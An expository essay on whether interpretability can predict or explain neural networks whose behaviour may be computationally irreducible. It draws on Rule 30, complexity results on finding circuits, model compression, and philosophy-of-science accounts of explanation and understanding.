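# What interpretability can promise when prediction requires running the model itself

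## What does it mean that a system can be predicted only by running it?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by constants called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear operation to the sums, commonly one that replaces every negative number with zero. Large networks have billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a large set of examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

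A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 forward passes.

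The people who build a model can read every weight and follow every multiplication, but they still can't explain why those weights produce the model's behaviour, because the weights were set by training rather than by a designer. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers look for parts that respond to particular features of the input, trace how those parts affect one another, and alter them to see how the output changes. One hope is that this work will let people predict what a model will do. But the study of much simpler programs has raised the possibility that, for some processes, there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to carry out the steps.

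### Computational irreducibility

Much of physics consists of shortcuts, such as a formula that gives the position of an idealised planet a thousand years from now without tracing the orbit in between. Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that such shortcuts exist only when the person predicting can use more sophisticated computations than the system performs. Some physical systems can act as universal computers, machines that can run any program. No computer is more sophisticated than that, so no general method can predict such a system's behaviour faster than the system produces it. Wolfram called this behaviour computationally irreducible. He also suspected that irreducibility is common, even among systems that are not universal computers, and that the solvable cases in textbooks may be the exception.

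In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram defines an irreducible system as one for which any method of prediction needs "almost as many steps" as the system itself takes. This definition leaves open how many steps count as "almost as many", and whether the prediction must pass through the same states as the system or merely take as long.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, set out to define this exactly. Requiring every program to pass through exactly the same states would be too strict, because a program could compute slightly altered versions of them and correct only the last one, which would not be a shortcut. Their definition therefore allows approximations. Let f(n) be the state after n steps, and let T(n) be the time the fastest step-by-step program needs to compute f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n), so that the average time per step is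 T(n)/n. Another program that computes f(n) for every n counts as an approximation of the step-by-step program if it produces, in order, intermediate results from which a fixed second program can recover f(1), f(2) and the rest, each in a time that is negligible compared with T(n)/n. The function f is irreducible if every program that computes it is an approximation in this sense, which means that no program can reach f(n) without passing through something close to each earlier state.

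From this, Zwirn and Delahaye proved that no program computes an irreducible f(n) more than a constant factor faster than the step-by-step program does. The reverse does not follow, since a computation can be slow without being irreducible. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) gives the factorial n! as an example. Every natural method seems to need about n multiplications, but it can do them in any order, so it need not compute the earlier factorials.

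Later definitions differ in how many cases must be hard to predict. Zwirn's 2013 paper has a strong form for functions that are irreducible at every n and a weaker one for functions that are irreducible at infinitely many n. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) requires that, for almost all starting states, prediction take time at least proportional to the number of steps.

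All these definitions concern a general method that works for every n. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that for a single case there is always a fast program that just prints the answer. They left open the problem of proving that an explicit, familiar process meets their definition.

### A shortcut, and a process without a known one

The rule x → ax mod m multiplies a whole number x by a fixed number a, divides by another fixed number m and keeps the remainder. Applying it a million times takes only 26 multiplications instead of a million, because the result is a^1,000,000 times the starting number, again keeping only the remainder. Squaring a gives a², squaring that gives a⁴, and 19 squarings reach a^524,288. Since 1,000,000 = 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64, six more multiplications combine the powers needed and a seventh brings in the starting number. Taking the remainder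 after each multiplication keeps the numbers short. The shortcut works because the way a product is grouped doesn't change its value.

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that a fixed local rule repeatedly turns into a new row. A cell in the new row is black if either the cell above and to the left is black or at least one of the other two cells above it (directly above, and above to the right) is black, but not both. If the first row has a single black cell, the column containing that cell begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white. Wolfram (2019) reported in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that after a billion steps the column had 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones, and that no statistical test had found a significant departure from randomness.

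Finding the nth cell of this column by running the system directly takes on the order of n² cell updates, or around a trillion for step 1,000,000. Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions: whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether the two colours occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n. In October 2026, *Rule 30*, a page of the website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, still listed all three as open.

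Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, speed up any one-dimensional automaton by composing its rule with itself, so that one larger step replaces several. The number of steps replaced grows only with the logarithm of n, so the saving is modest. Rule 150, a close relative of Rule 30, is far easier to predict, because any cell in its pattern takes only about log n operations to compute. In the column next to its centre, the colour depends on whether n, written in binary, ends in an even or odd number of zeros, which a machine with a handful of internal states could determine by reading the digits. For Rule 30, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this type, reading the digits from the lowest upwards, would need at least 8,191 states. This result rules out small machines of one kind, but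 not other shortcuts. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026), which studies compact representations of the same pattern, also gives no lower bound on the computation needed to find a cell in the centre column.

The irreducibility of Rule 30 is a conjecture, based on about forty years of failed attempts to find a shortcut. Proving that a computation has no shortcut is notoriously hard.

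### Chaos, randomness and undecidability

Three other ideas also put limits on prediction, and people often run them together with irreducibility.

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part and repeat. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point. Someone who knows only the first 50 binary digits of the starting number knows nothing about its value after 50 steps, but someone who has all the digits can find the value after 1,000,000 steps immediately by reading from digit 1,000,001. The obstacle to prediction in this system is missing information about the start. Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, so the start is fully known, but predicting a later state still requires the work of computing the steps. Wolfram made the same distinction in his 2002 book, writing that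 irreducibility can prevent prediction even when the forecaster has all the information.

In *Origins of Randomness in Physical Systems*, a second paper from 1985, Wolfram argued that behaviour fully determined by rules can look random in every practical experiment, even without noise from outside. But a sequence that looks random can still be easy to compute. For example, if you write the whole numbers one after another, 123456789101112 and so on, every block of digits turns up in the long run as often as every other block of its length. Yet finding the millionth digit takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The numbers with one to five digits fill the first 488,889 places, and counting on in sixes shows that the millionth digit is the 1 at the start of 185,185.

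Undecidability is a stronger barrier than irreducibility, which only means that finding the answer takes a lot of computation. No general procedure can answer an undecidable question, however long it runs. Such questions usually have no time limit. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid, anyone can learn what a pattern looks like after 1,000 steps by running 1,000 steps. But no program can correctly determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever die out. If a pattern does die out, running it will eventually show this, but if it doesn't, the run never ends. A neural network's forward pass always finishes, so its output on a given input is never undecidable.

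### Four questions about a model

"What will this model do?" can mean at least four things.

Predicting a model can mean determining what it does on a particular input. Anyone who has the model and the input can do this by running the model. A forward pass requires roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token and finishes in a fraction of a second on suitable hardware, so they don't need a shortcut through the network, whether or not one exists.

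Predicting a model can mean estimating what it does on average. Suppose a developer randomly samples 10,000 user requests and the model refuses 120 of them. The refusal rate for requests of that kind is then about 1.2 percent, give or take 0.2 percentage points. Counting the black and white cells in Rule 30 gives the same sort of knowledge, because the counts describe the first billion steps very well but don't prove anything about later steps.

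The question may instead be whether the model ever does a given thing, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. One example is enough to show that it does, but if we can only run the model, showing that it never does means trying every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input of 100 positions, there are 100,000^100 possible inputs, or 10^500. A machine doing a trillion forward passes a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^30. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but allowing only ten sensible tokens at each position still leaves 10^100. Cellular automata show the same gap between running a system once and searching all its inputs. Wolfram notes that running one for n steps from n given cells takes at most about n² updates, while finding out whether any starting row leads to a particular result can mean searching through 2^n rows.

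A proof can sometimes replace the search. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, showed that if Rule 30 starts from any finite, non-empty set of black cells, no column ever settles permanently on one colour. This result covers infinitely many starting rows and all future time, but it does not settle the first prize question, because longer repeating patterns remain possible. It does show that we can sometimes prove whether something will ever happen in a system even when we know no shortcut for forecasting its individual steps. Wolfram noted in 1985 that simpler computations might still answer some questions about irreducible systems.

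The last question is why the model does what it does. Running it gives the output and every intermediate number, but a list of billions of numbers explains very little. Even a good explanation may not give us a way to predict the output. If black is 1, white is 0, and p, q and r are the three cells above from left to right, Rule 30 sets the new cell to the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which has an easy formula. We can therefore identify the exact term that rules out the easy formula and still have no quick way to find the millionth cell.

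Running a model is a poor way to foresee its behaviour, not only because there are so many possible inputs but also because its interactions can be long. When a model works as an agent, running code or sending messages over hours or days, each input depends on what the model did earlier and how the world responded. To learn what happens at the thousandth step, one has to run the model together with everything it interacts with. That may include people, whose replies nobody can compute beforehand, and a different reply at the third step can change every input after it.

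Running a model to find out what it will do can also be dangerous. Engineers could learn whether a model would misuse control of a power grid by giving it that control, but by then it would be too late to prevent the misuse. They can run the model on a simulated grid as often as they like, but this directly shows only how it behaves in the simulation. To apply the result to the real grid, they also need an argument that the two grids are alike in the ways that matter.

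## Do trained neural networks allow any shortcut?

A shortcut through a neural network would be a way to get the same outputs with less computation, at least on the inputs that matter. It might be a smaller network, a part cut out of the original, or a set of rules that a person could apply. It would be easier to study than the whole model and take less compute to test on many inputs.

### Skipping layers

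Logic circuits, which are arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates, give one reason to doubt that such shortcuts exist. You can find a circuit's output from its input bits by working through the gates in order, which is easy but slow if the circuit is a million gates deep. Adding processors doesn't obviously help, because each gate's input depends on the output of the gate before it.

Computer scientists classify this task as P-complete. Any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, can be rewritten with little computation as a logic circuit to evaluate. A general method for evaluating deep circuits in a few parallel steps would therefore solve every such problem in a few parallel steps, including many that researchers have tried for decades to speed up this way without success. Most computer scientists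 conclude that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The same difficulty applies to neural networks because neurons can act as logic gates. If p and q are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes p + q − 1 and replaces negative results with zero acts as an AND gate. A neuron that computes 1 − p acts as a NOT gate. These two gates are enough to build any circuit.

P-completeness concerns how many steps must run in sequence, though, and leaves open whether the total arithmetic could shrink. It also concerns networks of unlimited depth, whereas a language model has a fixed number of layers. In a 100-layer model, a forward pass is a short chain of steps. The chain becomes long only when the model generates text, as a 500-token answer passes through 50,000 layers in sequence.

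### The cost of finding circuits

Interpretability researchers often hope that a small part of a network produces a given behaviour. They call such a part a circuit, meaning a set of connected neurons or larger components, not an arrangement of logic gates. If a small circuit reproduced the behaviour by itself, it would be a shortcut, and someone might also be able to understand it.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked how much computation it takes to find a small set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. They posed this as a yes-or-no problem for plain layered networks: given a network, an input and a number u, is there such a set of u or fewer neurons? They proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose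 proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. If P differs from NP, as is generally conjectured, no polynomial-time method solves it in every case.

The proof by Adolfi and colleagues starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding, given a list of people and of who knows whom, whether k of them all know one another. It turns any such list into a four-layer network with one neuron per person, one per pair who know each other, and two more. The weights are set so that a circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons suffices exactly when k people who all know one another exist. For k = 10, that means 45 neurons for the pairs, 10 for the people and 2 extra, or 57 in all. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also be a fast way to find such groups of people.

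Settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Assuming the usual conjectures, they showed that no polynomial-time method always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and that none can get arbitrarily close in percentage terms, even if it may take longer for greater accuracy. They also ruled out fast methods that are right with high probability or in all but a small number of cases. The result on arbitrarily close approximation does not by itself exclude a method that always comes within, say, a factor of two.

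Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) extended the analysis to many other searches in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is even harder, because checking each candidate circuit requires another search for an input on which it fails. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-hard. Limiting the number of layers doesn't make these searches tractable in general.

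A less demanding task, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy. Such a circuit reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it, but may also contain many neurons that do nothing useful. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so if neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order, some single removal must break the behaviour. A binary search finds that removal in about 20 tests for a million neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that widely used circuit-finding programs, which delete components one at a time if the effect is small, do well at this easier task. That would explain why researchers keep finding circuits that look convincing on the tested inputs but turn out to be larger than necessary or to fail on other inputs.

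All these theorems are about how much computation it takes to find a circuit. A circuit that took years to find might still be quick to run and simple to understand.

### Explanations that are simpler than the model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, considers whether a simple and exact explanation can exist at all, regardless of how hard it would be to find. Rao treats an explanation as a second function g that approximates the model f. The complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. By Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, if K(g) is less than K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f and g differ on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not have needed a longer one.

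The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of K and implies little about trained networks. It guarantees only that an explanation fails on at least one input, which could be one in 10^500. It also concerns the length of programs, not their running time. Rule 30, the cellular automaton with no known shortcut, can be programmed in a few lines but takes a long time to reach a late step, while a table of stored answers is a very long program that responds at once. Nobody knows K for any large model, and it could be far smaller than the file of weights, so a much shorter exact description of the model may exist.

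Rao also considers random functions, which assign yes or no to each string of n bits by coin flips. A complete table of answers takes 2^n bits. The counting argument in Rao's proof shows that, for nearly every such function, all explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length err on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims the same for explanations up to almost the full length of the table, which is too strong. An explanation that stores the correct answers for nine tenths of the inputs is only about nine tenths as long as the table, and it errs on at most a tenth of the inputs.

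Even the corrected result has little bearing on trained models, because they are nothing like random functions. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights can be stored in 1.6 trillion bits, while a random yes-or-no function on 10^500 possible inputs would need about 10^500 bits. By comparison, every language model is already an extremely compressed description of its own behaviour. According to Rao's abstract, explanations restricted to a region of inputs can also be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate in that region.

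Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a much stronger conclusion about large language models (LLMs), that the valuable part of a model is exactly the part that cannot be explained. On Cheng's definition, if a model could be fully explained, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on all inputs. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a program of the kind engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems proved weaker than LLMs, so Cheng infers that the rules cannot cover everything an LLM does.

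The weak step is the one from rules to expert systems. The failure of expert systems shows only how far people got by writing rules by hand. A trained network is also a finite list of exact instructions for arithmetic, and each instruction is readable. If "human-readable" means that a person can take in the whole set at once, then the premise is about human memory, and the history of expert systems is irrelevant to it. The last step also fails, because even if no set of rules could capture some of a model's abilities, others could be both useful and explained. For instance, a model's ability to add numbers is no less valuable if people can write down the method it uses.

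Cheng also argues that human language and logic are discrete while networks are continuous, so translating a network into language or logic always loses something. But networks run on digital computers, which store numbers with a limited number of digits, and they usually still work with fewer. Cheng grants that partial explanations are worth having, to narrow the most dangerous blind spots and to build local causal understanding.

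### What training finds

Training might favour networks that have no neat description even when a neat solution exists. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, looked for this in systems small enough to draw. In one, each position in a grid follows one of two cellular automaton rules. He repeatedly changed the rule at a random position and kept the change if it did not take the result further from a goal, such as producing a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps.

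The procedure worked. Different runs reached different solutions, and most looked complicated and had no mechanism that Wolfram could identify. Placing the second rule at one well-chosen position is enough to end the pattern on time, but random changes normally missed this simple solution. In a harder task, 50,000 random changes produced a grid that came close to computing a chosen numerical function, again with no apparent mechanism. Wolfram concludes that training picks out computations that "happen to work", and that there will be pockets of reducibility but no general account of what a trained system does.

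These experiments make it plausible that training passes over simple designs. They don't establish that the complicated ones lack shortcuts, since the evidence is mostly that nobody could see a mechanism in the pictures. Anyone who knows that the procedure selected for a lifetime of 50 can state the lifetime without running the grid, but only for the starting row used in the selection. When Wolfram tried every possible starting row on a grid trained to compute a function with the values 0 and 1, the most common result was a meaningless blank row, followed by exactly 0 and 1. Small changes to the starting row could switch the result, with no simple pattern to when they did.

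### Cheaper copies

Engineers have found several ways to make models do the same job with less computation. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, which also speeds up generation, because much of the time is spent moving weights out of memory. Wolfram found that a network of about 100 weights behaved roughly as before when its weights were restricted to a limited set of values. Pruning deletes weights or neurons, and Adolfi and colleagues quote a survey that found networks can often be heavily pruned with little or no loss in performance.

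Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one's output probabilities. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) used it to make *DistilBERT*, a version of the language model BERT that was 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster and kept 97 percent of BERT's score on a set of language tests.

A compressed copy of a model can match the original's score while giving different answers. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and its copy gets 50 of those wrong but 50 others right. Both score 80 percent, but on 100 questions one is right and the other is wrong. In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues found such differences in compressed language models whose overall accuracy had barely changed. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues pruned image classifiers and found the damage concentrated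 on a small share of images, often unusual ones. A compressed copy is therefore a good guide to a model's typical behaviour but is less reliable for rare behaviour, which is often what a safety test is looking for.

Speculative decoding gets around this problem by using the large model to check the copy's guesses. A small model guesses the next few tokens, say seven. The large model then processes all seven in one forward pass, which takes little longer than processing one because it can handle the positions in parallel. The program keeps the guesses before the first one the large model rejects, replaces that one with the large model's choice, and repeats from there. The resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

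If the small model guesses g tokens at a time and the large model accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others, each pass of the large model yields (1 − a^(g+1))/(1 − a) tokens on average. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023), Leviathan, Kalman and Matias used a model with 77 million weights to guess tokens for one with 11 billion that was translating English to German. When the large model always picked its most probable token, it accepted about 75 percent of the guesses. With seven guesses at a time, the formula gives 3.6 tokens per pass, and the measured speed-up was 3.4 times.

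A network less than a hundredth of the size could therefore predict three out of four of the large model's choices, but not whole texts. If each token has an independent 75 percent chance of being right, the chance of getting 100 in a row right is about 3 in 10 trillion. Someone who skipped the check wouldn't know which guesses were wrong, and one different token can change the rest of the answer. The method also saves time but not arithmetic, since the large model still processes every token it keeps, as well as the rejected ones.

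A threefold speed-up is compatible with computational irreducibility in the strict sense, because Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem allows constant-factor speed-ups.

### Worst cases and ordinary networks

The hardness proofs do not rule out much better results on the networks that people train. Proving that a problem is NP-hard only requires constructing some networks on which every fast method must fail. The networks in the proofs encode puzzles about mutual acquaintances, and training on photographs or text may never produce anything like them. Adolfi and colleagues note that some versions of circuit finding can be translated into satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but existing programs often solve large practical instances.

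In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input within a given range leads to an unwanted output. They started with a whole image-recognition network and removed one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier could prove that the remaining circuit's output stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's. The proof had to cover every one of the infinitely many small alterations of the chosen images.

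They compared these verified circuits with circuits found by testing only sampled inputs, on four standard image collections. All the verified circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the range, but only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the sampled ones did, depending on the collection. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 29.6 components on traffic signs, compared with 28.9. Each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, while the sampled ones took about a third of a second or less.

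Hadad and colleagues could sometimes show that a circuit was as small as possible. They looked for groups of components from which every valid circuit must include at least one member. A valid circuit therefore can't be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every group. In some runs, the circuit they had found was the same size as this set. Finding the smallest set is also an NP-complete problem, but existing software handled it.

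These were small vision networks, and the guarantees covered only slight changes to particular images. Verifiers still cannot handle the largest models. Circuits in language models also appear to be less stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits one standard method finds change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts used to define a behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. If such structure exists, they want researchers to identify it and build methods that exploit it, because only then could the methods come with guarantees.

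*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar gap between what is possible in principle and in practice. A neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so researchers can analyse the network itself, whereas a physicist's equations only approximate a material thing. Yet theory predicts little about large networks. Networks reliably improve with more computing power and tend to forget old material when retrained on new data, but such regularities usually hold only in closely related settings.

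Searches for shortcuts have found a threefold saving in one case and failed in another, so it is not clear that asking whether a network is reducible or irreducible is useful. A reader on the forum LessWrong raised this objection to Peter Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), which argued from irreducibility against relying on interpretability. The reader wrote that predictability is a matter of degree, and that the concept of irreducibility turns it into a yes-or-no property. Every science outside fundamental physics works with simplified models, which carry over to new conditions fairly well in chemistry and badly in ecology. Interpretability could end up closer to either, because networks are very complicated but experiments on them are easy to repeat.

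The objection is strongest for a single forward pass. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps, and the formal definitions concern processes of any length, so they don't classify networks as reducible or irreducible. Researchers can instead measure how much less compute a substitute needs, on which inputs it agrees with the original, and how badly it fails on the rest. When a model writes or acts at length, the number of steps grows, so the question of whether it is reducible has a definite meaning, but nobody has answered it for any large language model.

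## What kinds of understanding are possible without prediction?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether anyone can explain an event that they could not have predicted. If explanation always requires the ability to predict, then a process that can only be predicted by running it has no useful explanation, and there is little point in looking for one inside a neural network. Otherwise, it matters which kinds of explanation are possible without prediction.

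### Hempel's symmetry thesis

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as a deduction whose conclusion describes what happened. The premises must be true and testable and must include at least one general law, usually together with facts about the particular case. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury column drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass does. Both the drop and the rise follow from the laws of thermal expansion, the poor conductivity of glass and the facts about the thermometer.

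Anyone who had these premises beforehand could have deduced the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the outcome is already known. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. On this view, an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises, "if taken account of in time", could have been used to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

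Critics attacked both halves of the thesis. Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter in a history of the debate, collects the standard cases of prediction without explanation. A sharp drop in a barometer's reading lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. Long before Newton, mariners could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon without knowing why the two were related. People can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Astronomers can even deduce an eclipse from the later positions of the sun, earth and moon, which don't explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* adds the case of a man who takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so we can deduce that he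 won't, but the pills aren't the reason.

It is also possible to explain an event without being able to predict it. Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that evolutionary biology explains outcomes it could not have forecast. In the same year, Norwood Russell Hanson pointed to quantum mechanics, which explains single events, such as the decay of an atom, but rules out predicting when they will occur. Scriven also gave an everyday example in which a knee hits a desk and tips over an inkwell. The knock explains the spill, although nobody has stated a law about knees and inkwells. Hempel replied that such an explanation is a sketch of a fuller one that includes all the laws and conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the fuller version is the ideal, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and far too long for anyone to compute.

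A printout of every multiplication in a neural network's forward pass is a complete deduction of the output from the weights and the input. It has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim wanted an explanation to have, but it doesn't help anyone understand the model. Similarly, applying Rule 30, a cellular automaton with no known shortcut, step by step gives a complete deduction of any later cell. Explanations of this type therefore still exist for irreducible processes, but they may not be available in time to predict the result, because the deduction takes about as much work as the process itself.

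### Seeing what follows without calculating

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed that scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without performing exact calculations. Suppose someone heats a gas in a sealed, rigid container. A physicist who pictures the gas as a crowd of moving molecules sees at once that they will speed up and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. The physicist can see this without calculating the size of the increase or tracking every molecule, which would be impossible in practice.

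Whether a theory meets this criterion depends on the people using it and can change over time. Lord Kelvin thought the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory ended the hope that such models would work everywhere, and physicists learned to reason in other ways.

De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, went further and identified understanding a phenomenon with the ability to use a theory to generate predictions about it. Such understanding requires only coarse-grained prediction, which forecasts a general feature and leaves the details open. It is therefore possible without fine-grained prediction, which forecasts the exact course of events.

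People can still see some consequences of an irreducible process without running it. Anyone who knows Rule 30 can see that the pattern growing from a single black cell gains one cell on each side at every step, and that the new outermost cells are always black. After a million steps, the pattern is therefore 2,000,001 cells wide with a black cell at each end. But the consequences people can see may not be the ones they care about. For example, someone who wants to know the colour of the centre cell can't work it out from the pattern's width.

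### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argued that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. One example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Its strength is

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, doubling the distance halves it, and replacing copper with iron changes nothing. The law behind the formula also gives the field that would result from bending the wire into a circle.

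These questions must be about interventions, which are changes to a factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Turning a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. The relationship between the factor and the outcome must also hold under at least some interventions, a property Woodward calls invariance. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" isn't invariant even if it's true, because putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn it into a dime. An invariant relationship need not be a law of nature or hold everywhere, so this account also covers sciences that have few laws.

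Some what-if questions become hard to answer if a process is irreducible. If someone flips one cell in the first row of Rule 30, the only known way to learn whether the centre cell at step 1,000,000 changes colour is to run another long computation. Other questions stay easy, such as how far the effect of the flip can spread. After n steps it can't have reached any cell more than n places away, because each cell depends only on the cells nearest to it in the row above. Irreducibility also doesn't rule out explanations of regularities and averages, and Woodward's paper deals only with these, not with explanations of single events.

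People can answer any what-if question about a computer program by making the change and running the program again, but they get only one answer per run. An explanation covers a range of changes, including ones nobody has tried.

### Three ways to understand a heated house

When people can't predict exactly what a system will do, they can still understand its parts, its purpose or its past behavior. A house with an electric heater and a thermostat set to 20°C illustrates the difference between these three kinds of understanding.

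Mechanistic understanding means knowing what each part of a system does and how the parts interact to produce its behaviour. For example, a house has a thermostat whose switch closes when the air around it falls to 19.5°C and opens at 20.5°C. A 6-kilowatt heater runs while the switch is closed, and the walls leak 0.2 kilowatts for every degree of difference between inside and outside. When it is 5°C outside, the leak is about 0.2 × 15 = 3 kilowatts, so the heater runs half the time, or 12 hours a day. At −10°C the leak is 6 kilowatts and the heater has to run nonstop. At −15°C it can't keep up, and the house settles at 15°C. If the switch sticks closed on a 5°C day, the temperature climbs towards 35°C.

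Someone who knows the parts can work all this out without seeing the house in a hard frost or with a broken switch. They still can't say whether the heater will be on at 3:17 next Tuesday afternoon, because that depends on the weather and on who leaves the door open. Learning the parts also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to open the thermostat, trace the wires and measure the walls. If they overlook a wood stove or a hole in the roof, their answers will be wrong.

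Functional understanding is knowing what a system does or aims at without knowing how its parts bring that about. A visitor who knows only that the heating system keeps the house at 20°C has this kind of understanding. The visitor can predict that the house will be warm tomorrow morning, and that turning the dial to 22 will warm it to 22°C. The same description works for a gas boiler or a heat pump, and the visitor can learn it in an evening. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a version of functional understanding in which people predict a system's behavior from the beliefs and goals they attribute to it.

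Reasoning from a system's function fails when the system can't do its job. A visitor who knows only that the thermostat keeps the house at 20°C has no way of knowing that the heating can't manage this when it is below −10°C outside. The reasoning also fails if the visitor has the function slightly wrong. The thermostat actually keeps the air around its switch at 20°C. The difference doesn't matter until someone puts a lamp under the switch, which keeps the heating off and lets the rest of the house go cold.

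Statistical understanding means knowing how often kinds of behaviour occur across many cases, or what trend they follow. Suppose a meter has logged an average of 12 hours of heating a day in January and 8 in April. Someone who knows nothing about thermostats can use those figures to budget for next January. Collecting them takes no expertise, but it takes time, especially for rare events. A fault that occurs in one winter out of 20 has a 77 percent chance of not appearing in five winters of records.

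The bigger weakness of a record is that it can mislead when conditions change. If the owner insulates the walls and halves the leak, the old figures still suggest 12 hours a day in January, while the mechanism gives 6. Machine learning researchers call such a difference between the conditions of study and use a distribution shift. But records can also correct a mechanistic account. If the mechanism implies 12 hours and the meter shows 15, the account is missing something, perhaps a window that is always open.

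### Stepping through the model

Some people in machine learning set a stricter standard. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the output. He pointed out that size matters more for this than the type of model, so a compact neural network may be easier to simulate than a very deep decision tree. Large language models are far too large to meet this standard. A model with 10 billion weights needs about 20 billion arithmetic operations to process one token, which would take a person more than 600 years at one operation per second without sleep.

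Stepping through a model is running it by hand, so it doesn't by itself help anyone predict the output in advance. A child can apply Rule 30 to a row of cells without learning anything about row 1,000,000. A clerk could work through a small network correctly and never notice what the calculation was for. In contrast, the person who worked out the heating hours did so without simulating any of the switch's clicks. Mechanistic understanding is useful partly because it lets people skip most of the steps.

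### Applying the distinctions to neural networks

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that using AI safely requires "functional understanding", which means knowing what a network's components do and how they work together. Despite the name, this is mechanistic understanding that describes the components by their functions rather than by their individual weights.

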